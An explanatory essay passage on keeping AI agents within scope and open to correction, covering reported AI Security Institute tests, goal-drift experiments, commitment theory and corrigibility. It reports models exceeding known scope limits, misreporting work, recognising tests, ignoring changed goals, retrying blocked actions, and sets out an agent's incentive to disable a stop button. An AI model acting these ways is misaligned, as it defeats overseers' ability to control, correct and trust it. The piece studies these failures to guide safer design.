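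A model can also notice a limit and cross it anyway. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in simulated cybersecurity exercises, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because it thought the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. It completed unsanctioned attacks through simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the model may have realised that the exercises were simulated. Better memory wouldn't have helped in the runs where the model had already identified the limit.

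Training an agent to stay within its scope therefore needs to reward it for respecting a limit that gets in its way, as well as for recalling the limit. In a modest example, Tu and Tu's small model learned to use excess authority less often.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports. The model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete, but worse at staying within its permitted scope. It could carry on without asking permission and use outside tools or services even when that might be unsafe.

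Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on scope, authorisation and how it told users about its work. In some tests, it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. For the charity, an agent that both exceeded its authority and misreported its work would be worse than one with either fault alone, because the director relies partly on the agent's account to find out whether it stayed within its authority.

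Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the root cause of the deception and then use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It says the new model's documents and spreadsheets follow the user's directions more closely, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

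That doesn't settle whether the model keeps to its scope. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes a similar score somewhat less reassuring. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI improved on the version it shelved.

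### What if the principal changes her mind?

Suppose training succeeds, and the charity's agent holds to its objective through 300 decisions, misleading web pages and several compactions. On the second day, the trustees decide to open a service for carers instead of patients. An agent that resists everything that could shift its objective might resist the trustees' change too. Menon and colleagues raise this concern in their study of inherited drift. They add that the risk from deceptive models is currently limited because models cannot pursue a goal steadily for long.

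In the drift model, the correction strength *k* determines how quickly an agent returns to its target, but not what the target is. If the director changes the objective and the agent keeps checking against the old one, training that only raises *k* makes the agent return to the old objective faster.

Menon and colleagues tested this in their trading simulation. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then changed the goal in its system prompt to cutting emissions and let it continue for ten more steps. No message announced the change, and the agent still faced pressure in the simulation to abandon whichever goal was current. The researchers counted an agent as having switched if its average drift from the old profit goal exceeded 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold hardly mattered, because agents almost always followed one goal or the other completely.

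The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new objective. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched. Menon and colleagues can't tell whether the models that failed missed the change or noticed it and stuck with their earlier behaviour. People don't usually give new instructions by silently editing the old ones, and a person who had pursued profit for 15 quarters might miss the edit too.

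GPT-5.1 recovered best from another model's drift and also accepted the new goal, while Qwen did badly at both, so these results don't suggest that steadiness and openness to change are opposites. One explanation is that GPT-5.1 took its goal from the current system prompt and Qwen took it from the history, which would make Qwen both easy to lead astray and hard to redirect. Developers could train agents to accept a new goal only from the principal, using pairs of tasks in which the same sentence, such as "the goal is now to cut emissions", comes from the principal in one and from a news article in the other.

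### When should a commitment lapse?

Philosophers and computer scientists worked on a similar problem long before language models. In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque define a persistent goal as one that an agent keeps until it believes the goal has been achieved or never can be. They also allow a goal to depend on a reason, so that the agent can drop the goal if it comes to believe the reason no longer holds. They call commitment without this condition fanatical.

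*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes three kinds of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it believes success is impossible. An open-minded agent also drops it if it is no longer one of the agent's goals.

The charity's agent had a subgoal of estimating waits for three regions without referral figures. The kinds of commitment would affect it as follows:

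| Commitment | The estimates are finished | No usable data exists | The director finds the real figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Single-minded | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| Open-minded | Stops | Stops | Stops |

Open-minded commitment is clearly best for subgoals, because an agent should keep a subgoal only while it serves the parent goal. The early version of Opus 4.6 was at least single-minded at first, since it tried to quit when its target became unreachable, but the harness kept it working on the task.

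All of these conditions depend on what the agent believes. A model that explains away every sign of trouble never forms the belief that would release it from its commitment, so biased reasoning can make an open-minded agent behave like a blind one.

Open-mindedness is riskier for the governing objective. If the agent could drop the report whenever it judged the work no longer worthwhile, an emotional web page about another cause might persuade it to do so. Cohen and Levesque's dependent goals could prevent this by having the agent hold the objective on the condition that its principal still wants it. The emails about pensioners in the trading experiments would then be irrelevant, because they aren't evidence that the principal has changed her mind. A new instruction from her would end the old commitment without resistance from the agent.

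### Who may change the objective?

This solution needs the brief to name the people who can change it. The charity's director has that authority. The trustees employ her, but if their chair emails the agent a different request, the agent shouldn't have to work out who outranks whom. Web pages, publishers and sub-agents can supply reasons for a change, which the agent passes on to the director.

The agent also has to know that a message comes from the operator, and a model can't establish that from text alone. In Chen's tests of pinned rules, a fake operator message sometimes cancelled a rule. The harness can check which account sent the message, then store the new objective where only the harness can write.

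How much checking is worthwhile depends on the change. Suppose one message in 50 is fake. Obeying a fake order to stop might waste an hour, an average loss of 1.2 minutes per message. Obeying a fake permission to accept a licence might waste 30 hours of work, an average loss of 36 minutes per message. A four-minute check is therefore worth doing before the agent accepts the licence, but not before it stops. So the agent could stop when anyone on the charity's staff asks, but require the director's confirmation before it accepts more authority.

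The harness should notify the agent of any change to its objective as well as record it, giving the date and the old wording. The agent can then drop any subgoals that served only the old objective. If the session history is full of work towards that objective, starting a new session with the new brief may be safer than asking the agent to disregard that work.

### Corrigibility

AI researchers call an agent's willingness to accept correction "corrigibility". Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the idea to AI safety research in *Corrigibility* (2015). A corrigible system cooperates when its developers try to shut it down or change its goals, even though most goals give it a reason not to. Soares and colleagues ask that the system tolerate or assist correction, and that it not deceive or manipulate the people correcting it. It should also repair safety measures that break, or at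 least report the failure. Finally, it should preserve people's ability to correct it when it changes itself or creates other systems. For the charity, those other systems would include sub-agents.

Suppose an agent values a finished report at 10 and being stopped at 0, and there is a 30% chance that the director will stop it. Leaving her stop button alone is worth 7 on average, and disabling it is worth 10. A designer could remove the incentive to disable it by making the agent value being stopped at 10 as well. But then the agent would have no reason to spend effort maintaining or repairing the button. If it valued being stopped at 12, it would do better by getting itself stopped. Soares and colleagues examined more careful versions of this approach and found none that met all their requirements.

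Language-model agents don't calculate values like these, but training could produce a similar incentive. If a run scores zero whenever someone stops it, an agent that avoids being stopped will tend to score higher. Developers could leave interrupted runs out of the scoring, but this resembles setting both values to 10 and leaves the same gap.

Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in its incidents, but two models responded differently to correction when it replayed the incidents with Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks dangerous actions. After a block, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Until training makes agents reliably give up a blocked action, the director needs a stop button that works without the agent's cooperation, which Summer Yue lacked when she had to run to her computer.
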